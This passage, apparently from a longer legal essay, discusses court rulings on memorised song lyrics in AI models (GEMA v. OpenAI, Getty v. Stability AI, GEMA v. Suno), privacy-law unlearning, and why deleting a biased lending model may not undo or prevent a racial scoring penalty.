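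### Nine songs in Munich

A German court has come closer. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I) ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained unlawful copies of the lyrics (*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

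Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot plain questions, such as what the words of a given song were, and got recognisable lyrics without a web search. The judges ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. To argue that a user can provoke such results, OpenAI set the chatbot thirteen small riddles whose combined answers made lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this helped GEMA, because it showed how much steering a user needs when the questions don't ask for the lyrics directly.

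OpenAI also argued that its models hold only patterns learned from all their training data. The judges replied that they did not need to know how memorisation works or find a separate part of the model for each song. An MP3 file is a copy even though compression has discarded part of the recording, and some image files scatter their information throughout the file. It was enough that the parameters as a whole contained the lyrics and that simple questions could bring them out. This reasoning avoids the need to find where a model stores what it has learned, which is what makes learned associations hard to remove.

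The court did not order OpenAI to destroy the models. It banned the company from reproducing the lyrics in its models without GEMA's consent, and separately from reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. A good filter might satisfy the second ban, but it could not satisfy the first because the copies would remain in the model.

In practice, the first ban may have nearly the same effect as deletion. OpenAI wanted GEMA to post a large security before enforcing the judgment, to cover the profits OpenAI would lose if it had to withdraw the models for about 18 months until the appeal. The judges answered that OpenAI could reasonably be expected to train a new model, which OpenAI itself had estimated would take six months. They set the security at €200,000 for each ban and gave OpenAI no grace period. OpenAI could also pay for a licence, and GEMA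 has made clear that it wants licence fees from AI companies, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

In the same month, an English court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to because, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out, Getty had neither alleged nor proved that the model had memorised any of its pictures.

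OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case could go to the European Union's Court of Justice, according to the law firm MME (2026). The music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026. That day the same Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose model generates music, in a judgment that is also not final. The order in LG München I (2026) forbids Suno to copy five songs and the chorus of a sixth, including in the United States to train a music model.

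If the Munich reasoning is upheld, it will help owners of texts that a model can reproduce, but not the Black applicant, because a 30-point penalty is not a copy of anything.

### What privacy law wants a model to forget

Under the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion, European data-protection authorities already have to ask Wilf-Townsend's question about alternatives, because they must consider proportionality and retraining before they order a company to erase a model. The FTC's standard wording does not require this.

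Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?* (2026, *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*) that lawmakers wrote privacy statutes with databases in mind. A company can delete a person's row from a database table, but a generative model draws general patterns from its data and has no such row to delete. They add that a model may meet the technical standard for unlearning and still contain patterns that shape what it generates about the person or help someone identify them. The law can then fail in its aim of giving people control over how others represent them.

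They therefore see unlearning as a partial remedy, to be combined with outside oversight, collecting less data and limiting its use. They would match the remedy to the harm, with targeted unlearning for smaller violations and deletion of the whole model for serious ones.

Their point about leftover patterns is also an argument against deletion, because if a company deletes the model and trains a new one on the remaining data, the new model will learn the same patterns.

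### Learning the same thing again

The same is true of race. A lender that deletes its model still needs a way to score applicants, and a replacement trained on the lender's own records can relearn the old penalty. An order in the FTC's usual wording would not forbid this, because the new model contains no unlawful data.

Deleting a model can make the harm it caused harder to repair. Hospitals could restore Black patients' lost waiting time because they still had the old kidney formula and could work out how it had affected each patient. To find out whom it wrongly refused, a lender would need to rescore past applicants with and without the penalty before deleting its model, because it couldn't do so afterwards.
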